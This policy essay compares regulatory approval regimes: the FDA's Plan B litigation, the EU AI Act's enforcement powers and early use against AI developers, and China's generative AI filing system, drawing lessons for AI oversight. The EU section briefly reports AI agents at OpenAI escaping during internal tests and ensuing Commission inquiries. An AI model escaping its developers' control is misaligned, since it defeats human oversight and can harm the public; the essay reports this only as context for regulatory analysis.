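Written criteria didn't keep politics out of the FDA's decisions on Plan B, a pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy after unprotected sex. The FDA's test for allowing a drug to be sold without a prescription is whether consumers can understand how to use it safely and effectively. The agency approved Plan B in 1999 for women with a prescription. Campaigners then petitioned for sales without one, and sued in January 2005. In 2006 the FDA dropped the prescription requirement, but only for women aged 18 and over.

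In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), federal judge Edward Korman ruled that the FDA had acted "in bad faith and in response to political pressure" and departed from its normal procedures, according to *Tummino v. Hamburg*, a case page by the Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for access to contraception. Korman traced the pressure to the Bush White House. He ordered the FDA to extend access to 17-year-olds because the evidence it had accepted for 18-year-olds applied equally to them. He left the decision about younger girls to the FDA, partly because a new president had just nominated new leaders for the agency.

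The FDA took almost three more years. In December 2011 its scientists and commissioner agreed that a one-pill version was safe for all ages without a prescription. But the Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the commissioner to refuse, and President Obama endorsed her decision. Sebelius said the manufacturer's studies had no data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some of whom are about 11. The FDA denied the campaigners' petition five days later.

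In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Judge Korman struck down the refusal as arbitrary. Sebelius had overruled the FDA on a matter Congress had left mainly to the agency, and the FDA had abandoned several of its own policies to obey her. Under one of those policies, stores could sell drugs without a prescription even if the FDA had found them unsafe for children, as long as the label carried a warning. "The standards are the same for aspirin and for contraceptives," Korman wrote. The government said in June 2013 that it would drop its appeal, according to JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013).

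Sebelius's point about missing data had merit, and a Cabinet member answers to the public in a way that a government scientist doesn't. Korman inferred her political motive partly from circumstances, including her failure to submit a sworn statement. But his ruling didn't depend on knowing her motive, because he could compare her decision with how the FDA treated other drugs.

The criteria therefore made it possible to prove the interference, but they didn't prevent it under either a Republican or a Democratic administration. More than eight years passed between the lawsuit and the government's decision to give up, and by then the original two-pill Plan B was no longer on sale. An AI developer that needed eight years to prove favouritism would win the right to release an obsolete model.

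### What the EU's AI Act lets the Commission do

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones, which could pose a "systemic risk" across the EU. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers meant to escalate: the Commission can ask for information, evaluate a model, and request measures.

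Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the developer's information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying. An alert from a panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the model's weights and everything the developer's own staff can access. The Commission must also consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. In November, OpenAI's private assessors accepted far less access than this regulation allows.

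The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a developer:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Only the second item includes the phrase about serious concern. Read literally, the Commission needs a stronger finding to ask for a better filter than to ask for a recall. Legislators can hardly have wanted that. EU courts generally require measures to be proportionate, so they would probably expect strong evidence before a recall, even though the text does not explicitly require it.

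Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the limit would be €1.2 billion. A developer that earned much more than that from one model might consider refusing the request.

The procedural rules the Commission adopted in July come closer to allowing an outright block. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding (one that looks right at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act. The rules set no limit on how long the measures can last. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a blocking power in a regulation meant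 to settle procedure, and no court has yet ruled on this.

Developers get some protection. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read confidential evidence that the company itself may not see. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the AI Act.

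Article 93 also allows bargaining. A developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The commitments must address a systemic risk, so offering the Commission a cheap software contract wouldn't qualify. The Commission also has milder leverage. According to Christoph, it says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign a voluntary code of practice and ask more questions of those that don't, such as Meta.

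### What the Commission has used since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.) More than 30 companies received requests. Some had to explain how they secure and monitor their models and use outside testers, and others how they comply with copyright law.

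Asked about OpenAI's escaped agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

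The Commission is planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly not until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only asked for information. By early December it had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or asked any developer to withdraw a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners and researchers have urged EU leaders to use every step up to removal from the market.

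The European Commission has broad powers but has so far acted slowly, whereas the US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within a day of hearing about a flaw. The Commission may be acting carefully, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it is also short of staff and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a decision to treat OpenAI leniently could reflect weak evidence or fear of a trade dispute. Outsiders could tell which only if the Commission explained why it had not acted.

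### China's assessment and filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before launching.

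A 2024 technical standard sets the pass marks for the assessment. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse at most 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

Officials still have a lot of discretion in applying these numbers, because they can run their own tests and decide whether an answer is acceptable. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and what counts as a violation can change with the news. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that one company had failed its first attempt without being given a clear explanation, asked its competitors what to change, and passed after several months. The regulator publishes the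 names of services it has accepted, 302 by the end of 2024, but not its refusals or the reasons for them, so outsiders can't check whether it treats similar companies alike.

China's system offers little evidence about whether approval before launch would catch the dangers that American proposals focus on. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights, and none specifically covers helping someone hack a network or make a pathogen. The filing duty applies to the public service, not the weights, so it doesn't restrain a company that only publishes weights for others to run. Hundreds of services have been approved, and Chinese laboratories have kept producing strong models. Requiring approval before launch therefore need not stop an AI industry, though it's unknown how much the requirement has slowed China's.

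### Which lessons carry over to AI

The Plan B campaigners won because a judge could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds and one drug with another. Frontier models are fewer than drugs and differ more from one another, so a developer would find it harder to find a comparable case. An AI law could partly make up for this by requiring the agency to run the same tests on every frontier model and keep the results, even for models it takes no action against. The FAA's hidden crash estimate is a reason to make officials publish their grounds for mild decisions too.

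The five-day review by a separate safety board should also work for AI, if the board has people who can test a model. It would be more useful for AI than for aviation, because a model loses its value quickly.

Accident investigation is harder to copy for AI. The FAA changed its mind after investigators who didn't work for Boeing produced wreckage and flight data. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, so an agency would need a legal right to seize records before it could investigate in the same way.

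Grounding also works because every aircraft has to land. The 2019 order let planes already in the air finish their flights but not take off again. The same kind of order would work for a hosted model, but not for published weights.

Foreign regulators may be able to put pressure on the US over AI as they did over the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, when they grounded the plane and left the FAA among the last regulators still letting it fly. If the EU withdrew a hosted model after a published evaluation, an American official who wanted to spare its developer would have to explain what the Europeans had got wrong. But dozens of countries could ground the MAX without understanding its software, because two of the planes had crashed. Very few governments can test a frontier model themselves, and without an obvious disaster the others would have little evidence to act on.
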